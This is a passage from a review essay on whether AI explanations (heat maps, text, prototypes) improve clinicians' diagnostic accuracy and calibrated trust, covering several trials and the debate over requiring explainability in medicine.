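| Nothing else | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The groups that benefited more from correct advice were also harmed more by incorrect advice. The explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more often without helping them judge whether it was right. The overall differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but when the AI was wrong, text explanations did significantly more harm than the prediction alone (p = 0.035).

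Text had the best overall figure largely because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. These balance when

$$4.8\,p = 6.5\,(1-p), \qquad p \approx 0.58$$

If the two effects stayed the same, people using an AI that was right less than 58% of the time would do better without the text. A classifier's accuracy might fall below that level on types of skin or lesion that were rare in its training data, and people using it at home would not know.

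The text also had no direct connection to the classifier's reasoning, because a separate model, GPT-4V, wrote it to support whatever the classifier had predicted. For one harmless mole that the classifier had labelled a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". This seemed plausible because the mole was unusual. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious text might mislead people less.

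The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They looked at a photograph and typed up to three possible diagnoses, while the text box suggested matching names from a list of 445 skin diseases. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. This rose by 25.8 percentage points when they saw the prediction alone and by 17.7 when they saw the prediction with text.

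Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with only the prediction. That is true of the averages, but the difference of 8.1 points has a confidence interval from −20.7 to +4.4 and a p-value of 0.268. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that text made physicians less accurate, though it gives no sign that text improved their accuracy. Text did seem to help physicians match their confidence to their accuracy, as the correlation between the two was 0.494 with text, compared with 0.084 without AI.

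Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resisted the AI's mistakes, because their accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. However, the physicians got only about one answer in nine right, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without changing her score. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better test.

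The comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task, has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and found more of them among the students. But someone who ignored the AI and knew little about skin disease would also fit this definition. Experience may protect doctors from bad explanations, but these measures partly reflect how much people already knew.

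It may also matter whether physicians see the AI's answer before giving their own. Half of the participants answered first, and the others saw the AI's answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes seeing the AI first as a weak point even for physicians. Among those who got text, the share of deferential physicians was 19 points higher when the AI came first. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight conditions, so that difference is only three or four people, and final accuracy did not depend on the order. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first is still an easy precaution.

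### Radiologists and medical students

The language model in the dermatology study explained another model's prediction, but the one in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, made the diagnosis itself. The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The other three each got a different form of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each.

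| | Diagnosis only | Step-by-step reasoning | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 80% | 65% (first on the list) |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 12.2 | 2.5 |
| Agreed with a right diagnosis, explanation right | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Agreed with a right diagnosis, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Agreed with a wrong diagnosis, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |

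Radiologists who got GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who got only its diagnosis (p = 0.040). This is the most favourable result for explanations in any of the 2026 trials, but the two groups got different advice. GPT-4 diagnosed one more of the 20 cases correctly when it wrote out its reasoning. That case alone would have added 5 points if every radiologist had followed GPT-4 on it and would otherwise have been wrong.

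Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right (p = 0.016). They also ran a separate analysis of only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In these cases, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis only, and reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this analysis excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference, but those are also the cases where some groups got better advice than others. It is therefore unclear how much of the 7.2 points came from the explanation.

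They suggest that the reasoning worked because it helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors. The table doesn't support this in the comparison with radiologists who saw only the diagnosis, because both groups accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses. The groups differed most on correct diagnoses with faulty explanations, which the reasoning group accepted more often, so the reasoning seems to have persuaded radiologists more than it helped them check. None of these rates is precise, because there were only four wrong diagnoses in the reasoning format and five in the diagnosis-only format.

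The list of five did much worse. Radiologists agreed with its first diagnosis 80% of the time when both the diagnosis and its justification were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues think a list can look complete and discourage people from considering anything else. GPT-4 is an old model, so its accuracy in this trial is a poor guide to how accurate current models' advice is, but newer models still make mistakes for radiologists to catch.

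Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 111 medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group had no help from a language model, one got reliable explanations, and one got authoritative but flawed explanations.

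The misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly raise it. The students who were misled also couldn't tell from their own confidence which of their answers were right. These results should concern medical schools, but the trial had no group that got the same AI answers without explanations, so the harm could come from the wrong answers, the reasons given for them, or both.

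### How much clinicians differ

An average can also hide differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Each clinician assessed 65 images in three stages, first without AI, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanations compared parts of the image with parts of training images, to show, for example, that the fetus looks like a 30-week fetus in the training data.

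The average error fell from 23.5 days without AI to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). All ten participants went through the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The researchers also used a statistical test meant for separate groups. Because the same people took part in every stage, a paired test might have been more sensitive.

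The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so clinicians who copied it would usually have done better. Nicolson and colleagues therefore measured how often reliance was appropriate, meaning that clinicians relied on the model when its estimate was better than their own and didn't when it was worse. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of estimates without explanations and 69.2% with them, not a significant change. With explanations, underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance. Most of the experiments described so far focused on the danger of overreliance, but doctors also make avoidable errors when they ignore a better estimate.

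Clinicians reacted very differently to the explanations. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it on every image both before and after. Some clinicians' errors grew when they got explanations, and others' shrank.

Sonographers who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them did tend to improve (a correlation of −0.74 between this rating and the change in error). But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including the participants' age, experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not have chosen in advance which sonographers should get explanations. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a predictor. The task was also unusual, because sonographers usually take measurements rather than estimate age by eye.

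### The wider evidence from medical imaging

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Of these, 34 directly measured the effect on decisions. They classed the effect as positive in 23 studies, mixed in six, absent in four and negative in one.

We can't tell from the 23 positive results how often explanations improved decisions, because the review counts studies that compared explained AI with no AI alongside those that isolated the explanation's effect. One of the 23 is the neurosurgeon study, where nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction. The median number of clinicians was only ten, and the review rates just eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias.

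Several of those eight don't measure clinical decisions. For example, one surveyed the opinions of 97 clinicians, and another used 118 people who were not medical experts. Four are more relevant, including the neurosurgeon study. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, accuracy was lower with more detailed explanations than with the simplest form of AI advice. In an emergency department, 45 physicians who received predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps for chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 cases did not change their diagnoses.

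The fourth, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, tested clinical geneticists on recognising genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Changes in accuracy followed similar trends with and without explanations. However, average confidence fell more with explanations when the AI was wrong (by 0.154, versus 0.056 without) and rose more when it was right (by 0.409, versus 0.296 without). Better calibration would produce this pattern, but the uncertainty is large and the researchers say they would need more participants to confirm it.

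The strongest studies in the review give no clear evidence that explanations make clinicians more accurate. Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations make clinicians safer when the AI is wrong. Two found that explanations improved safety, two found that they reduced it, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both of the positive studies used explanations designed to make doctors compare alternatives.

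### From test cases to patients

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignettes, which are written cases or images that clinicians assess for a study. With vignettes, researchers can give many clinicians the same advice and deliberately make some of it wrong, which would be unethical with real patients. But vignettes leave out much of the information doctors normally use. The physicians in the dermatology study could not examine the patient, ask how long a rash had been there or order a biopsy. With that information, they might have caught more of the AI's errors and had less need for an explanation.

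Errors are also unusually common in these experiments. Half of the AI-assisted cases in the *JAMA* trial came from a biased model. A doctor who uses a good system for months may see so few errors that she stops checking, in which case a vignette study would underestimate overreliance. Or she may learn which kinds of patient the system gets wrong, which six cases are too few to show. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time to see whether their trust became better calibrated, they stopped reading the explanations, or their skills declined.

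Diagnosing a vignette correctly also doesn't show that a patient would have a better outcome. A mistaken diagnosis of pneumonia might lead to a few unnecessary antibiotics, or it might delay treatment for heart failure. The review found almost no evidence on patient outcomes.

Only four of the 51 studies, including the emergency department study, took place in real or nearly real clinical work. If the predictions and heat maps together changed no diagnoses in that department, the heat maps can't have improved any. Another of the four, on narrowing of the carotid artery, reported better diagnoses at three centres, so the lack of effect in one busy department doesn't settle whether explanations help. Hospitals could test this more directly by randomly assigning clinicians to the same AI with or without explanations, then recording their errors and their patients' outcomes over several months.

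## Does clinicians' trust follow the quality of the explanation?

It is easy to confuse the claim that clinicians' trust should depend on how faithful an explanation is with the claim that it actually does.

The argument for the first claim is about information. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases. If its heat maps are faithful, they might look sensible in 90% of the cases where it is right, but in only 40% of those where it is wrong, because many of its errors come from shortcuts that a doctor would recognise. A sensible map then raises the chance that the advice is right from 80% to 90%:

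$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4} = 0.9$$

A map that looks wrong lowers the chance that the AI is right to 40%. Suppose instead that the maps are unfaithful and look sensible in 90% of cases whether the AI is right or wrong. The chance then stays at 80% whatever the doctor sees, so the map gives her no reason to change her mind.

An unfaithful explanation can still separate right from wrong advice by accident, as the random words did in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. It can also add information from outside the model it is meant to explain. A language model asked to justify another model's wrong diagnosis may find little evidence for it, and a weak justification would be a useful warning. But the justification is then a second opinion on the patient and does not describe the first model's reasoning.

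An explanation can be faithful even when the advice is wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested clinical language models and found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. A faithful explanation helps clinicians only if they can judge the reasons it gives.

There is also a case for relying on a model's tested performance instead of explanations. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, call this extrinsic trust, as opposed to intrinsic trust in the model's reasoning. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* includes the argument that clinicians don't need a detailed explanation of each output if they are satisfied that the system is accurate and reliable. Tested performance is a good basis for deciding whether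 to use a system, but doctors can't use it to identify which of the system's answers to reject.

### Doctors who saw a faithfulness score

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing the second claim. In this study, 22 doctors and 22 computer science students saw chest X-rays of pneumonia or a collapsed lung, each with a heat map and a faithfulness score between 0 and 1, and said whether they would recommend the model. The score represented how often a simple model built from the explanation gives about the same output as the real model on slightly altered inputs. The map marked either the diseased area or an irrelevant one, and the score was either very high or very low, giving four combinations.

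The doctors' trust in the model depended on where the map pointed, not on the map's faithfulness score. This is reasonable when the score is high, because a faithful map of an irrelevant area shows that the model is using a shortcut. When the score is low, the map gives almost no information about the model, so a doctor should give the same trust rating wherever it points. Even then, the doctors trusted the model more when the map marked the disease.

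The students' trust tended to follow the score, but that result is weaker. To exclude students with medical knowledge, Han and colleagues analysed only those who had misclassified all four X-rays. Someone guessing between two answers gets all four wrong one time in 16, so the filter probably left few students, and some of them may have mistaken each disease for the other.

The study used no real model. The researchers drew the maps in Adobe Illustrator, made up the scores and told participants that every model was 97% accurate. Doctors who had only just learned what the score meant may have preferred to rely on what they already knew about lungs. The study shows that the score did not outweigh a plausible map in doctors' judgments, but they might respond differently to a measure they had used for years.

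### Boxes against prototype images

A randomised experiment published in the journal *Radiology* in 2024 tested whether the form of an explanation changes trust. The participants were 220 US physicians, 132 in radiology and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with a short patient history, then saw advice from an AI called ChestAId, which they could accept, modify or reject. The advice was right for six cases and wrong for two, arranged at random.

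Half of the design concerned the type of AI explanation. Some physicians saw boxes drawn around the important parts of the X-ray. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar.

| | Boxes | Prototype images |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
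| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The difference for right advice was statistically significant, but the difference for wrong advice was not (p = 0.39). ChestAId did not exist, and three radiologists had drawn the boxes and chosen the prototypes. Neither explanation could be faithful to a model's computation, so faithfulness cannot explain why physicians responded differently to them.

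The researchers suggest that the cause was "simple trust", which they describe as reliance without verification. They measured it as the percentage by which a physician's final diagnosis agreed with the advice, divided by the seconds spent considering the advice. A physician who fully adopted the advice would score about 10 after 10 seconds and about 5 after 20 seconds. Quick disagreement gives a large negative score. Simple trust was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong.

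The measure can't distinguish a physician who skips the check from one who checks faster. A box shows her where to look, so she may need less time to confirm a real finding. The individual cases partly support this reading. When the advice was right, boxes helped most on a rib fracture (64% accuracy against 46%) and a hiatus hernia (97% against 80%), while accuracy on a pneumonia in the right upper lobe was about the same with either explanation. But faster checking doesn't explain why simple trust also rose when the advice was wrong, unless the physicians were checking badly.

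These differences did not show up in the physicians' own ratings. They found the advice about equally useful with either explanation and were about equally confident in their diagnoses. The AI's stated confidence was a random number between 65% and 94%, so it was unrelated to whether the advice was right, but it still affected how the explanations compared. With correct advice, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with prototypes only when the stated confidence was high, while radiologists did so only when it was low.

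### The break-even point

In the experiment, the advice was right 75% of the time. Overall accuracy was therefore about

$$0.75 \times 92.8 + 0.25 \times 23.6 = 75.5\% \quad\text{with boxes}$$

$$0.75 \times 85.3 + 0.25 \times 26.1 = 70.5\% \quad\text{with prototypes}$$

Boxes gained 7.5 points when the advice was right and lost 2.5 when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of cases where the advice is right, the two kinds of explanation break even when

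$$7.5\,p = 2.5\,(1-p), \qquad p = 0.25$$

On these figures, showing boxes would raise a hospital's average accuracy with any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. But physicians who saw boxes were no better at catching the AI's errors, and may have been slightly worse. Trusting the AI more quickly can raise average accuracy because most of its advice is correct.

The 25% is a rough estimate because there were few wrong-advice cases. If we treat the decisions as independent, the 95% interval for the effect of boxes on wrong advice runs from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 6. The break-even point would be about 59% with the largest loss, and there would be none with the largest gain, because boxes would then help with both right and wrong advice. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than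 advice alone.

### When the explanation and the advice don't match

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) used a real model whose explanations varied in quality. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 images: 20 with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both. The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time.

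Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. Kayser and colleagues say explicitly that this is different from faithfulness. They named the four combinations as follows:

| | Advice wrong | Advice right |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower-rated explanation** | Revealing | Confusing |
| **Higher-rated explanation** | Misleading | Convincing |

Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the advice, as in the revealing and convincing cases. In these cases, a heat map and text together raised accuracy compared with no explanation, though the paper reports the gain as 4.3 points in one passage and 6.3 in another. In the confusing and misleading cases, where the two did not match, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Over all images, the gains and losses cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

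Participants took the quality of the explanation as a sign of the quality of the advice, at least with the visual explanations. This works when better explanations accompany better advice, as they usually did here, because wrong advice tended to come with less correct information. It fails when a model gives accurate details in support of a wrong diagnosis.

Written explanations were the most persuasive. When the advice was wrong but the text was rated relatively highly, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. Text was also the most popular format on average, and heat maps were the least popular. Participants thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although both used the same classifier. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people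 in the dermatology study often found vague or generic rationales more convincing.

A written explanation can include arguments against an answer as well as for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which did not test clinicians, found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation gave both sides. People who were unsure whether they could solve the problem were the most easily misled by a short account of the AI's reasoning. Doctors are similarly unsure whenever they ask for help with a case they can't diagnose.

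### More explanation, the same trust

In the breast cancer study mentioned earlier, *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) tested whether more explanation builds more trust. The 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, with ten images at each of four levels of explanation. The AI was 81% accurate. The table gives the estimates from the researchers' statistical model, with trust on a five-point scale.

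| What the AI showed | Trust | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 3.03 | 73.6% |
| Diagnosis and probabilities | 2.98 | 74.1% |
| The same, with the tumour's location | 3.09 | 66.3% |
| The same, with areas of high and low confidence | 2.89 | 66.8% |

None of the changes in trust was statistically significant, but both drops in accuracy were. Clinicians also found the most detailed version harder to understand and spent longer on it. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that the simplest of the four designs was the best.

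The fall in accuracy of about 7 points may have another cause. Everyone saw the levels in the same order, so tiredness or a harder set of images could have lowered accuracy at the third and fourth levels. The tumour outline came from a separate network that locates tumours, so it didn't show which features the classifier had used.

The trust ratings may not measure much beyond agreement. Clinicians rated their trust in each suggestion and their agreement with it, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.85. A clinician who trusts the AI when its suggestion matches her own view will not catch errors they share. A separate analysis of the same experiment found that trust and agreement fell slightly when the AI gave its answer a probability below 90%, which is sensible if the AI is wrong more often at low probabilities.

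### Two explanations of one alert

If trust depended on faithfulness, we would expect clinicians to worry when two methods explain the same prediction differently. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient will deteriorate. For each of two patients, two explanation methods each listed the three factors that contributed most to the alert. For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that later triggered the alarm at the top, and the second left it out. For the other patient, both methods listed the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently.

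The disagreement didn't trouble the clinicians much, as long as the alert was accurate. One senior doctor pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong. Twelve of the 14 said they trust a system more when it fits their own reasoning. A neonatal doctor preferred one of the two methods because "it fits with my ground truth".

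This attitude makes sense for an alert meant mainly to send someone to the bedside. A poor explanation matters little there, because examining the patient gives the doctor new evidence. The attitude makes less sense for a diagnosis that she can't easily check. Rahman and colleagues also used only correct alerts, so the interviews can't show how clinicians would react to conflicting explanations when the prediction might be wrong.

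The clinicians' preference for one method measures only how plausible its explanations seem to them. The model could have predicted the deterioration from something other than the vital sign that triggered the alarm. If so, the list that seemed wrong may have been the more faithful one.

### Making explanations agree with doctors

If plausible explanations increase clinicians' trust, developers have a reason to make explanations more plausible. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with kidney specialists and obstetricians, reports that illogical feature weights made trust drop immediately and severely. When the AI disagreed with the clinicians, they learned from it only if its rationale was clinically plausible.

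He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, built plausibility into the calculation. Their system recommends insulin doses and explains them with a version of Shapley values that includes interactions between features. The software chooses the scores that minimise

$$\text{misfit to the model} + \lambda \times \text{conflict with medical knowledge}$$

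where λ sets the strength of the second term. Three experts reviewed the explanations, and engineers adjusted the constraints until the experts agreed that the results matched medical common sense.

The second term can make an explanation less faithful to the model. If the dosing model had learned a bad rule, like the asthma rule in the pneumonia project, the penalty would tend to remove that rule from the explanation while leaving it in the model. The constraints might also make an explanation more faithful, because Shapley values are estimates and some of the unreasonable scores could be noise. To find out which is happening, researchers could change the features whose scores the constraints altered and see whether the recommended dose changes.

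With the system's help, junior clinicians chose doses more accurately and became more confident. Senior clinicians also became more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

### What the reviews count

In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and found only ten that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five of the studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the effect varied with factors such as the explanation's form. One of the ten studies had two participants, and another did not clearly report how many it had.

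In a newer, more positive count, Ud Din and colleagues found that explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments in medical imaging. But neither count measures whether the extra trust was deserved. In one study that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, 41 physicians and pharmacists were more inclined to accept chemotherapy recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them spot incorrect recommendations.

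Most of the evidence is self-reported. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that 57 of 140 studies measured trust, and 41 of these relied mainly on questionnaires. The trust people report can differ from how much they rely on the AI. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants rated wrong recommendations as less trustworthy than right ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected about one in six of the right ones. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found only five studies that measured attitudes, decisions and performance together.

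### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied the measured faithfulness of a real model's explanations while keeping their plausibility the same, so we can't tell whether clinicians would benefit from more faithful explanations or only respond to more plausible ones.

A suitable experiment could use 50 chest X-rays, all showing a chest drain, and two classifiers presented as one AI. The first relies on the lung edge and correctly reports a collapsed lung on 40 of the X-rays. The second relies on the drain and wrongly reports a collapsed lung on the other 10, where the lung has re-expanded. The researchers would confirm what each classifier uses by covering the lung edge and the drain separately, using more than one kind of fill.

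One group of clinicians would see faithful heat maps, which mark the lung edge on the 40 and the drain on the ten. A second group would see the same number of each map, but assigned without regard to which classifier gave the answer, so eight of the drain maps would fall on right answers and two on wrong ones. A third group would see only the advice. A separate panel of radiologists would rate all the maps to check that the two sets were equally plausible overall.

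Consider a clinician who accepts the advice whenever the map marks the lung edge and rejects it whenever the map marks the drain:

| | Faithful maps | Shuffled maps |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Advice accepted overall | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

She accepts the same amount of advice in both groups, so a questionnaire about her general trust might well show no difference between them. Real clinicians would gain less from the faithful maps than she does, because they can also look for the lung edge themselves. If they accepted as much wrong advice with faithful maps as with shuffled ones, faithfulness would not have helped them catch this kind of error.

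A stricter version would keep plausibility the same for each X-ray by pairing maps that the panel rates equally but that score differently on a deletion test. Clinicians would have little basis for telling the maps apart by sight, so half of the clinicians could also see the test result, such as how far the AI's score fell when software covered the marked area, compared with other areas of the same size. This would repeat the test by Han and colleagues with real maps and measured scores, and show whether clinicians use evidence of faithfulness when they can't judge it from the picture.

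## Should medicine require explanations?

Regulators have to write rules for medical AI now, without knowing whether faithful explanations improve care. They could require an explanation with every prediction, models that people can interpret, or only evidence that the model works.

### The case for a duty to explain

In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) argue that doctors and patients are owed explanations. A patient who can't find out why a system recommended an operation can't properly weigh the advice against her values, so her consent is not fully informed. Her doctor remains responsible for the decision and needs grounds for accepting or rejecting the advice. Developers can also use explanations to discover that a model relies on a shortcut. Amann and colleagues conclude that leaving explainability out of clinical decision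 support threatens the core ethical values of medicine.

Consent is the weakest of these arguments. A patient deciding about an operation needs to know what the AI contributed, how often it is wrong for people like her, and what her alternatives are. A heat map shows none of this, and an unfaithful one misinforms her. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests. In an earlier paper on "contestable" diagnosis, they proposed giving patients information about the data the system used, its possible biases, its performance, and how the work was split between the AI and the staff. A hospital could provide all of this even if nobody could explain the model's individual predictions.

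The argument from responsibility is stronger, but it works only for faithful explanations. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis because of a convincing but unfaithful heat map, the map makes it harder to establish who was at fault. The seller may even shift the blame onto her by saying that she had the chance to check.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept that many criticisms of current explanation methods are valid. But they defend explanations as a way for people to keep control of AI systems, and they think clinical validation alone can't guarantee that control.

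### The case for validation instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to give doctors trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients. Even a correct heat map shows only where the important part of the image is. The doctor has to guess what the model found there, and she tends to assume it was what she would have looked for. They want developers to test models thoroughly, on their own patients and on other hospitals' patients, and they advise against making explanations a condition of clinical use. They do see a role for explanations in auditing a model as a whole.

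Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that because many of the AI devices on the US market are black boxes, requiring explanations would in practice mean requiring post-hoc ones. A post-hoc explanation may give doctors only the feeling of understanding the model, and it does little for accountability if it doesn't match what the model computed.

Alex London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) defends the use of black-box models in medicine by comparing them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Medicine has also adopted treatments that were backed by good theories but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, careful evidence that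 something works matters more than an explanation of why it works.

The comparison is useful but limited, because a drug is more stable than a model. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while a network can fail when a hospital buys a new scanner or changes how it labels X-rays. Regulators also usually expect randomised trials of new drugs in patients, whereas developers have tested many medical models only on stored data. London's argument therefore supports using unexplained models that have passed tests as demanding as those for drugs, and most models have not. It also supports approving a model for one defined use, as regulators do with drugs, because a rule like the asthma one can be safe for one use and dangerous for another.

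### Models that people can read

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin rejects both black boxes and post-hoc explanations of them in favor of models that are readable from the start. She argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so nobody would need the original. If the explanation matches on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which those are.

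Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features, such as age and blood pressure. Many models usually fit the same dataset about equally well, so one of them has a fair chance of being simple. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs as well. Her milder proposal would require anyone selling a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

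For patient records, the evidence supports the view that readable models can be as accurate as less readable ones. On a pneumonia dataset, the readable model built by Caruana and colleagues was slightly more accurate than every other model they tried.

Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. In *A case-based interpretable deep learning model for classification of mass lesions in digital mammography*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) built a network that compares parts of a breast mass with parts of known examples and uses the similarities to classify the edge of the mass. They found it no less accurate on this task than a black box trained on the same data.

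Another mammography paper co-authored by Rudin did find a loss of accuracy. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) is a simplified version of Mirai, a black box that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammogram. AsymMirai bases its prediction on differences between the left and right breasts. Its AUC was 0.79 for cancer within one year, against 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 for cancer within five years, against 0.71. That loss might be acceptable for a model that doctors can check.

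Both models are also only partly readable, because each still uses ordinary network layers to turn the image into features. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar network that compares parts of photographs with examples. Compressing the images, which people barely notice, could greatly change the network's similarity scores. A doctor who reads "this edge resembles that one" may therefore see a different resemblance from the one the network computed.

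In genomics, interpretable models have done well on narrow tasks. *Deciphering RNA splicing logic with interpretable machine learning* (Liao, Sudarshan and Regev, 2023) describes a network that predicts how cells splice short, artificial pieces of RNA. The network was about as accurate as the best models for the task, and a user can trace every step from sequence to prediction. *ExplaiNN* (Novakovsky, Fornes and colleagues, 2023) predicts where transcription factors bind about as well as leading models do. It adds up the outputs of many small networks, each of which detects one pattern in the DNA.

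A simple sum has a known weakness, though. Take the earlier gene that needs both of its binding sites. The best sum of separate effects, if all four combinations of sites are equally common, is

$$\hat f = -0.25 + 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

This is wrong by 0.25 for every combination. Adding a term for the pair fixes the error, and Caruana and colleagues added such terms for some pairs of patient features. But the number of possible terms grows quickly when a model has to account for many motifs at many distances. Neither of these genomic models makes predictions as broad as AlphaGenome's.

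Rudin's claim therefore holds up well for tables of patient data, holds for some image and DNA tasks, and is unproven for the broadest models. Her milder proposal doesn't depend on whether the claim holds for every model, because it would only show a hospital how much accuracy, if any, it loses by choosing a readable one.

### Do explanations catch errors that validation misses?

Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients or to make good decisions with it. This approach is helpful because it turns much of the dispute into questions that evidence can answer.

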